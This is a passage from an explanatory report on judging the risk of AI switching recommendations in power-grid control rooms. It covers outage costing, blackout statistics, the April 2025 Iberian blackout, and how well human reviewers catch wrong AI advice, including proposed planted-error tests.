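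Dogoulis and Cordy call the predicted loading "risk", but it includes neither a probability nor a loss. It also covers only the next five-minute step, so an action that relieves a line now and causes trouble an hour later can get a good score. Because the network learned from a simulator, it can't predict a failure that the simulator leaves out.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures safety more broadly, counting nodes with unacceptable voltages as well as overloaded lines. During training, a language model suggests corrections to poor switching actions, and a power-flow simulator checks each correction before the agent learns from it. The paper reports longer survival and fewer violations than comparable methods on grids of 36 and 118 substations. This produces a better-trained agent, but the simulator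 checks corrections during training, not before an operator acts.

All three studies used simulated grids, and Fuxjäger and colleagues write that there is "still a long way to a real control room". Grid operators are, however, already using or testing GridOptions and the program by Westerbeck and colleagues. Such trials can show whether predicted flows match the measured ones, but they can hardly test predictions of a cascade, because nobody would carry out a switching action they expected to cause one.

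### What an outage costs

A simulation gives the lost supply in megawatts. To compare the switching with a €200,000 bill, the operator has to multiply by the length of the outage and by a price per megawatt-hour. The running example uses €10,000:

- Local outage: 250 MW × 2 hours × €10,000 = €5 million
- Cascade: 20,000 MW × 10 hours × €10,000 = €2 billion

Economists call this price the value of lost load, and they disagree about it because nobody buys and sells blackouts. They can ask customers how much they would pay to avoid a power cut or how much compensation they would accept for one, but the second amount is usually much higher. Another method divides economic output by electricity use, which treats an office that can catch up the next day like a factory whose product is ruined.

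*The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain* (London Economics, 2013) estimates the value at £16,940 per megawatt-hour for a winter weekday at peak demand, or about €20,000 at the time. At that value, the expected loss from switching doubles to €299,400, and changing generator output becomes the better choice. The decision reverses at about €13,400 per megawatt-hour, so two competent economists whose estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure could give the operator opposite advice about the same outage.

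A single price also doesn't account for how the cost of each hour changes during an outage. The first hour may stop a production line, while the tenth can exhaust the batteries of telephone masts and the fuel of a hospital's generator. An average price per megawatt-hour is the same whether or not the 250 MW includes that hospital, and it may leave out deaths altogether.

The duration of the cascade is uncertain too. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator warned that the process for restoring the country's electricity supply had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). If the cascade in the example lasted a little over 14 hours instead of 10, the generator change would be the cheaper option.

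The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal provides a rough check on the invented €2 billion. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. If all that demand had stayed disconnected until restoration was complete, the loss at €10,000 per megawatt-hour would have been €4.8 billion. Power came back gradually, so the loss was lower. If half the demand was disconnected on average, it was €2.4 billion.

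### How much depends on the cascade

In the running example, only 1% of executed errors start a cascade, but cascades account for about 80% of the average severity of €24.95 million.

The decision reverses when the average severity reaches €33.3 million, because 0.6% of recommendations are both wrong and carried out, and 0.006 × €33.3 million = €200,000. If q is the share of executed errors that start a cascade, the break-even point is:

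€5 million × (1 − q) + €2 billion × q = €33.3 million

This gives a q of about 1.4%. An engineer should recommend the switching if they estimate that 1 in 100 executed errors would start a cascade, but not if they estimate 1 in 70. Cascades are too rare for the company to learn from its own experience which estimate is right, so the figure has to come from a simulator or from records of blackouts elsewhere.

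### Why blackout averages settle slowly

Past blackouts include many small ones and a few enormous ones. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) examined 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. The larger ones fitted a power law, in which the chance of a blackout exceeding a given size falls by the same factor, estimated at about 20, each time that size increases tenfold.

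Suppose 1 in 20 blackouts exceeds a certain size. If the power law holds above that size, 1 in 400 exceeds ten times that size. If sizes instead followed an exponential curve, which falls much faster, the chance would be about 1 in 10 trillion. An engineer who used the exponential curve would dismiss a blackout that is quite likely over a few decades under the power law. But Clauset and colleagues had only about 60 blackouts in the part of the data that fitted the power law, and they couldn't rule out several other curves. The evidence for a heavy tail is good, but the tail's exact shape is uncertain.

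A heavy tail makes an average unreliable because one event can outweigh all the earlier ones. Halving the error of an average normally takes about four times as much data, but with this power law it takes about 20 times as much. A grid can't lose more than its entire demand, so the normal rule applies eventually, but only once the records contain several of the largest possible blackouts. Until then, the average will usually be too low, and it will jump when the next huge blackout occurs.

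Cascades help explain the tail. In a simple model, each failure causes λ further failures on average, so a single failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − λ) failures, including the first. That total is 5 when λ is 0.8 and 10 when λ is 0.9. A simulator that slightly underestimates how easily failures spread on a heavily loaded grid can therefore greatly underestimate the total number of failures.

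### What the models missed on 28 April 2025

At 12:33 that day, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes it as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. Nothing indicates that an AI recommendation played any part, but the case is useful because investigators have documented what the operators' calculations had and hadn't covered.

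Power Peak Digest reports that regional coordinators had found no violations of the N-1 rule in their planning checks and considered the grid secure. Half an hour before the collapse, power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the voltage at 12:32 was still below 420 kilovolts, within Spain's limit of 435.

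Over the next minute or so, the voltage rose and protection systems began to disconnect generators. A transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and a further 928 MW within about two seconds of that. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, so each loss raised the voltage further and led to more disconnections. The Spanish and Portuguese grids then lost synchronization with the rest of Europe's. Automatic systems cut off customers, as designed, but ENTSO-E found that this could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage.

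None of this required unknown physics. Most of what went wrong was in the equipment and in the assumptions about it:

- Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that its daily calculations always assumed that all generators met their legal obligations. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that several conventional generators delivered less than 75% of the required reactive power at critical moments.
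- Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If such a plant absorbs 20 units at full output, it absorbs 10 at half output, whatever the voltage is doing.
- A significant number of renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the limit specified at their grid connection, and some had protection settings below the legal limits.
- Operators could not see in real time how much reactive power was missing.

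The relay in the three-line example caused the same kind of error, but on the real grid the error involved many plants at once. A simulator that uses the legal requirements as inputs will predict how the grid would behave if it complied with them.

The Iberian case also shows a weakness in AI tools that judge an action by line loading. ENTSO-E lists lower line loading among the causes of the voltage rise, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. A score based on the most heavily loaded line, such as Dogoulis and Cordy's, might therefore have improved while the grid became more dangerous. The voltage count used by Zhang and colleagues would be more relevant, but a check at 12:32 could still have shown every voltage within Spain's limits.

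The collapse was also fast, taking less than 90 seconds. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that control-room tools typically rerun their analysis every five or ten minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them, so rapid switching can happen faster than they can analyze it. Spain had devices that absorb reactive power, but staff connected them by hand, and about 42% of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Faster calculation would have helped only if equipment could also have responded faster.

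### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

EPRI describes earlier warning signs. On 22 April, the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and exceeded 440 kilovolts in places. Two days later, it fell by a similar amount just as quickly. Based on its analysis on 27 April, Red Eléctrica designated two generators to control voltage in the south-west the next day. One became unavailable that night, and the grid operator did not schedule a replacement. On 28 April, the grid ran with fewer large voltage-controlling generators than on any other day recorded in 2025.

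Supporters of calculation can fairly cite this as evidence, since the planning analysis identified a need that the grid didn't meet. EPRI stresses that any material change in the inputs may require a new analysis. It does not show that the missing generator would have prevented the blackout, and the public reports it reviewed do not explain the decision to go without one.

The Spanish power companies' association goes further, saying that Red Eléctrica failed to correct a known weakness despite several earlier alerts, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The companies have an obvious interest in blaming the grid operator, and two of them, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review.

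*Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, states that none of the oscillations before the blackout met the official scale's criteria for an incident. The overvoltage in Spain didn't meet them either, because the voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds and only periods of more than 30 seconds count. A risk model trained on officially recorded violations could have learned that such events don't matter.

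Planners could have foreseen the blackout, which helps the supporters' case, but they did not, as the critics would expect. People had seen rapid voltage changes six days earlier, and ENTSO-E considers the solutions already technically feasible. But nobody had combined the low generator count, the wrong protection settings and the weak reactive response in one calculation that predicted a blackout. An operator with only minutes to judge a single switching action would have been even less likely to do so.

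EPRI gives two other cases in which solar or wind equipment did not behave as expected. In Brazil in 2023, operators were unaware of the risks they were running because the models were inaccurate, and the failure of one line started a cascade that cut off power to about 30 million people. In Sri Lanka in February 2025, a prolonged fault caused many small solar units to disconnect, and 22 million people lost power. Investigators had to go door to door to collect records from thousands of devices.

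### When the measurements are wrong

Even a perfect model gives a wrong answer if it starts from the wrong state. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at the Texas City refinery in March 2005, staff were filling a tall distillation tower with its outlet closed. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, the level instrument showed about 8 feet and falling while the liquid was rising to 158 feet.

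A simulator that started from the faulty instrument's reading would have indicated that more filling was safe. Comparing that reading with independent flow measurements could have exposed the fault, because subtracting the outflow from the inflow would have shown that the tower was far too full. The investigators criticised the control-room display for not presenting this balance.

Grid software makes similar comparisons. If meters show 300 MW entering a substation and 240 MW leaving it, and nothing there uses the other 60 MW, at least one meter is wrong. This check works only where there are more measurements than the calculation needs. In Spain, local grid companies had no actual output data from generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar, so they had nothing to compare with their estimates. An AI tool that uses the same estimates can't check them either, however well it searches for remedies.

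### Links between sectors

A power-flow calculation covers the grid only up to the customer's connection, but an outage often causes harm beyond that point. The Iberian blackout, for example, stranded people on trains (Insurance Journal, 2025). A railway's own simulator might correctly predict how trains reroute around a closed station but be unable to represent every station losing power at once.

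Some effects of a power cut also feed back into the grid. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts hit facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which reduced generation further. A grid model that treats the gas supply as fixed will miss that further loss. Telephone networks create a similar problem during restoration, because engineers need them to restart the grid and they need electricity to run.

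Joining the simulators of all these sectors would cover more paths, but it would also take longer to run and add settings that may be wrong. For a decision within minutes, studying the links in advance and adding their cost to the severity is more practical. In the running example, switching stops being the cheaper option once these costs raise the cascade's severity by about 42%, to €2.84 billion.

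### A test for the simulators

The Iberian data allow a fairly direct test. Independent teams could run the model that planners used for 28 April with only the information available the evening before. They could then repeat the run with the real protection settings and the reactive power that generators actually delivered.

If only the corrected version predicts a cascade, the main problem is poor data, and operators can reduce it by auditing relays and power stations. If the corrected version also predicts no cascade, the critics are right that such models leave out the paths that matter. The teams should run the same test for 22 and 24 April and for several hundred quiet days, because a model that predicts a cascade every day is no use to an operator.

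EPRI found that the reports it reviewed contain neither the network layout that planners studied nor a list of the tools in Red Eléctrica's control room, so someone would have to release that information. The teams would also know how the day ended and might be tempted to adjust a model until it produced a blackout. Predictions recorded in advance would be more convincing. Before each switching action, the operator could store the simulator's predicted flows and voltages, then compare them with measurements a few minutes later. Spanish operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of 28 April alone, so a company could learn within weeks how accurate its simulator is for ordinary actions, and on which days its errors start to grow.

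## Does human review catch wrong recommendations?

Every approach to judging risk relies on human review to some extent. The expected loss of €149,700 in the running example and the matrix rating that puts the chance of harm at 0.6% instead of 2% both depend on the assumption that reviewers stop 70% of wrong recommendations. Many hard limits also require human approval for the most dangerous actions.

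The expected loss of switching is 0.02 × (1 − catch rate) × €24.95 million. It reaches €200,000, the cost of changing generator output, when the catch rate falls to about 60%. A harm bound is more demanding because it requires a minimum that the catch rate is unlikely to fall below, rather than an average. If up to 5% of recommendations may be wrong and the threshold for harm is 1%, the operator has to be confident that review stops at least 80% of the wrong ones.

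Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that wrong recommendations will be caught. Srivastava and Sah rate how automated a system is by who makes the decision, how easily people can override it and how quickly they can detect a failure, and they use the worst of the three ratings. A control room where a person approves every action can therefore count as highly automated if mistakes go unnoticed for hours.

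### Catch rate and false rejection

To judge its reviewers, the company needs to know both their catch rate and their false rejection rate, which is the share of correct recommendations they reject. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the tool useless.

The running example assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. Suppose they reject 10% of them. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject 14 that are wrong and 98 that are right, so seven out of eight rejections would be mistakes. Managers who noticed this might press the reviewers to approve more, which could lower the catch rate.

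Each rejection also costs €200,000 for the generator change. With 10% false rejections, the expected cost of using the tool rises to about €172,000 per recommendation. If false rejections exceed about 24%, the company would pay less by ignoring the tool and always changing generator output.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes between following wrong advice and missing a problem because the system didn't point it out, and notes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A catch rate measures only how often people follow wrong advice. It leaves out cases where the tool overlooks a problem, such as an overloaded line, because there is no recommendation to review.

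People can also trust a tool too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less than half as often. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. If grid operators behave similarly, rejecting correct advice will be their more common mistake. But in the running example, following a wrong switching recommendation costs on average about 125 times as much as rejecting a correct one.

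### An experiment in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI assistant in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde. The 47 participants were students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering. All of them had on-screen procedures for dealing with alarms. One group also had a panel with the AI's diagnosis, a short procedure and an exact control setting. (The paper gives the group sizes as 23 and 25, which add up to 48.)

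Each participant worked through three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to slow a pump while a backup started up.
- A cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and they had to keep the reactor under control while a colleague in the plant worked on the fault.

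The researchers collected plant logs, eye-tracking data, smartwatch readings and questionnaires. The group with AI support reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. The plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups.

The paper contradicts itself on two important points, so it is weak evidence on either. Overall performance was better without the AI according to the results section, but better with it according to the discussion. The abstract reports that the AI increased situational awareness (how well people understand what is going on), but the results show a decrease.

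The study by Abbas and colleagues also didn't test wrong advice. It treated the AI's settings as ideal and counted any departure from them as an error, so a participant who rejected a dangerous setting would have received a worse score. The eye-tracking data do suggest that people might miss wrong advice because they don't check it enough against the procedures. During critical alarms, participants with AI support looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, although some used both.

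### A randomised study with planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues planted errors, though in an office task. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables. The first three were either all right or all wrong, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which contained an error.

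The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. The last column shows what the switching in the running example would cost if grid reviewers did equally well:

| Planted error | Catch rate | Expected loss of switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% | €90,000 |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% | €115,000 |
| Number that breaks the rules of the task | 31% | €344,000 |

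Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table, but to find the third they had to understand the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen. On a power grid, the first two might correspond to a recommendation that names the wrong line, and the third to one that leaves the relays unable to detect a fault.

An average catch rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose reviewers stop 70% of the errors that would cause a local outage but only 31% of those that would start a cascade. The overall catch rate is still 69.6%, because only 1% of errors would start a cascade. But the expected loss from switching rises from €149,700 to about €306,000, so the operator should change generator output instead.

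Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors than the others. Control room operators might have the same problem if they must justify every rejection in writing but can approve with a click. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but also rejected more correct figures. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor whether the first three figures were right or wrong made a meaningful difference.

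These catch rates may not carry over to a control room. The participants were not experts, and more than half of the scored figures were wrong, compared with 2% of recommendations in the running example. The study also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it didn't measure how many errors people would have made by themselves.

### Experts on familiar tasks

Professionals may be better than online workers at catching wrong recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from online workers doing tasks such as judging whether a criminal will reoffend. Three studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence, and all four studies that found no automation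 bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that online workers have little incentive to check advice carefully. An engineer who would have to answer for a blackout has much more reason to check. But the separate experiments compared in the review also differed in other ways. Many of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future from incomplete data, which is harder than checking a fact. A switching recommendation also depends on a forecast, so even experienced operators might rely on it more than they would on a tool that reads meters.

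Several recent projects have given AI advice to people who run physical systems, but they didn't measure how often those people caught wrong recommendations. *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing in Underground Room-and-Pillar Coal Mines* (2026) recorded how often six people with mining experience followed recommended routes. High agreement is good only if the routes are safe, so it can't replace a catch rate. AI4REALNET has also demonstrated its assistants. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists robustness, transparency, explainability and usability among the project's performance indicators, but a tool could score well on all four even if its users missed most of its errors.

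### Rare errors, time pressure and workload

If a control room receives 100 recommendations a year and 2% are wrong, ten operators who share the reviews equally would each see a wrong one about every five years. After years of correct advice, even a conscientious person may check less carefully. Studies in which a quarter or half of the advice is wrong can't measure this effect, because their participants soon learn to expect errors.

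Reviewers may also have little time to check. In simulated air traffic, 93.5% of the advisories in *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) came at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict, and in that time people had to understand, accept and carry out the manoeuvre. Beck and colleagues' participants took 48 seconds on average to check one number in a table. Day-ahead grid planners have more time, so a catch rate measured in their work may overstate how many wrong recommendations people would catch in real-time operation.

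A reviewer may also have too many decisions to check. Spanish operators made 100 or more switching actions on the morning of the 2025 blackout. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken over eight hours, so one reviewer could not have kept up.

A busy operator may reject good advice as well as approve bad advice. At the German rail network company DB InfraGO, an assistant recommends changes such as letting one train overtake another. According to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025), the recommendations appear in a separate window, and a dispatcher who agrees with one has to phone the local signal setter. Some recommendations therefore go unused, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts. In the planned new version, the dispatcher can accept or reject a recommendation in the main control system and needs to talk to the signal setter only if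 they disagree. Fewer good recommendations should then go unused, but the phone call also gave two people a chance to notice a bad one.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer has to know the grid well enough to recognise a bad action, and operators gain much of that knowledge by solving problems themselves. Marot and colleagues consider over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks of AI assistants in control rooms. They warn that operators could gradually lose their expertise, which could be catastrophic when the tool fails. They base this warning on earlier work about automation, not on measurements at RTE.

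Even a slow decline in the catch rate would matter. If it started at 70% and fell by two percentage points a year, it would drop below the break-even value after about five years. The company might not notice, because its records would contain hardly any wrong recommendations. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and solving some problems by hand. This takes staff time and offsets part of what the tool saves, so managers have to keep this practice going when the control room is short-staffed.

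### Explanations and displayed risk scores

A common proposal is to explain each recommendation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that operators need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind each one. Ziadeh and Knoche report that describing a model's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in some experimental studies, but had no effect or only added to the workload in others.

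An explanation is most likely to help if it contains something the reviewer can check. For example, an operator who reads that a breaker is closed, but knows it is open, can stop the action. Reading only that the action will relieve the overloaded line would not help the operator find this error, and may make them more confident in the advice.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and can decide more accurately when they form their own view first. Operators could write down a remedy before they open the tool's list, which would also keep them in practice. But they would then have to do the search that the tool was supposed to save them. They may have time for this in day-ahead planning, but not when a line is already overloaded.

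Showing reviewers a risk score could draw their attention to the most dangerous recommendations, but it could also make them careless about the rest. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of wrong recommendations without a score. With one, they catch 80% of the wrong recommendations marked as risky but only 40% of those marked as safe. They then catch more errors overall only if the score marks more than three quarters of the wrong recommendations as risky. A score from the same model that made the recommendation may not reach that threshold, because the model will mark errors it can't detect as safe.

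### When two checks miss the same errors

A company may add a second check, such as another reviewer or a simulation. The benefit depends on how the two checks' failures are related, as with Srivastava's two safeguards, which could fail together anywhere from 0 to 10% of the time. In the worst case, every error that gets past the better check also gets past the other, so using both catches no more errors than using the better one alone.

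Suppose the grid operator in the running example adds a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of errors, 9% get past both, and the expected loss of switching falls from €149,700 to about €45,000. If they miss exactly the same errors, the expected loss doesn't change.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors without talking to each other, because some errors are harder to see. If half of all errors are easy to see and half are hard, and reviewers catch 82% of the easy ones and 31% of the hard ones (the rates from Beck and colleagues), one reviewer misses 43.5% on average. If a second reviewer's misses were unrelated to the first's, both would miss 19% of errors. But because both find the same errors hard, they would both miss about 3% of the easy errors and 48% of the hard ones, or 25% overall.

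Seeing the same recommendation can also lead reviewers to make the same errors. Earlier research on labelling text found that people's errors were more systematic after they had seen automatic suggestions than when they worked alone. Beck and colleagues, who cite this research, warn that agreement between reviewers may therefore make the results look better than they are. For example, two operators who approve a switching action may have made the same mistake because they started from the same suggestion.

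A second check is more valuable if it uses different information. In the formaldehyde experiment, the assistant displayed a learned model's exact control setting only if it fell within a range calculated by a separate model based on expert knowledge. That check can stop a bad setting, but both models use the plant's measurements, so a faulty sensor could make both wrong. A phone call to the substation would not depend on the same measurement. The second reviewer could also look for a remedy without seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare the two.

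### What operators know that the model does not

The best argument for review is that operators have information the models lack. They may know that a crew is working near a line, that a breaker tends to stick in cold weather or that a large factory will start up early. Marot and colleagues describe RTE's operators as having deep knowledge of the equipment and behavior of their area of the grid. Hard limits and simulations can't use such knowledge unless somebody has entered it.

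Operators can also learn when to distrust a tool. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, found that controllers work safely even though their current tools are not fully dependable. Controllers know where each tool is reliable and work around its weaknesses. They learn this through daily use and by sharing experiences with colleagues. The study concludes that an AI tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

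This is good evidence that people can work safely with imperfect tools, but it may apply less to an AI system that is rarely wrong and changes often. Controllers soon learn a tool's weakness if it fails in the same way every week, but an operator who sees one wrong recommendation every five years has little to learn from, and a model update may make even that experience irrelevant. Operators could learn faster if grid companies shared their examples of wrong recommendations and used them in training.

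Reviewed recommendations also have to be compared with what operators would choose without the tool, because people who search for remedies by hand under time pressure make mistakes too. If they choose a harmful switching action 2% of the time, combining an AI tool that has the same error rate with a reviewer who catches half of its errors would be an improvement, provided the errors are equally serious.

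### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A grid company could measure how often its staff catch wrong recommendations by inserting some into realistic work on a simulator. It could follow the design of an experiment in emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians handled time-critical cases with a simulated AI system, and each received nine correct and three deliberately wrong recommendations. The researchers told them that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

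For a control room, the test could work as follows:

1. Engineers collect real errors from the tool and add others that experts consider plausible, including some that would start a cascade.
2. Before the test, the company sets the catch rate and the false rejection rate that it requires.
3. Working operators review recommendations at their normal pace, with the usual alarms, phone calls and night shifts.
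4. The simulator also presents some problems that the tool fails to mention, to measure how often operators overlook them.
5. Some sessions take place without the AI system, and others with explanations or risk scores, in random order.
6. Engineers report the results separately for each type of error.

Measuring how often operators catch errors is difficult mainly because realistic errors are rare. If operators catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 79%, which is barely enough to show that the catch rate is above the break-even value. The true uncertainty is larger because some operators will be better than others. At an error rate of 2%, planting 100 errors requires 5,000 recommendations. If each review lasts ten minutes, 20 operators would need about 42 hours each, or roughly a working week.

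Raising the error rate to 25% would cut the time to just over three hours each, but operators would then expect errors and probably catch more of them. The company could run some sessions at 25% and others at 2% to see how much the catch rate drops when errors are rare.

In the running example, only 1 in 100 executed errors starts a cascade, so 100 planted errors in realistic proportions would include about one that does. Engineers should plant cascade-starting errors more often and analyse them separately, because their catch rate can change the decision. If reviewers catch 70% of the other errors, the decision reverses when they catch fewer than about 57% of the cascade-starting ones.

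The company could also have two operators review the same recommendations separately to measure how often they miss the same errors. If each misses 30 of 100 errors and 25 of those are the same, a second reviewer catches only five more. The company could then compare that gain with the gain from a second check that uses different data. It should also repeat the test every year or two, including the sessions without the AI system, to find out whether operators are losing the skills they need for review.
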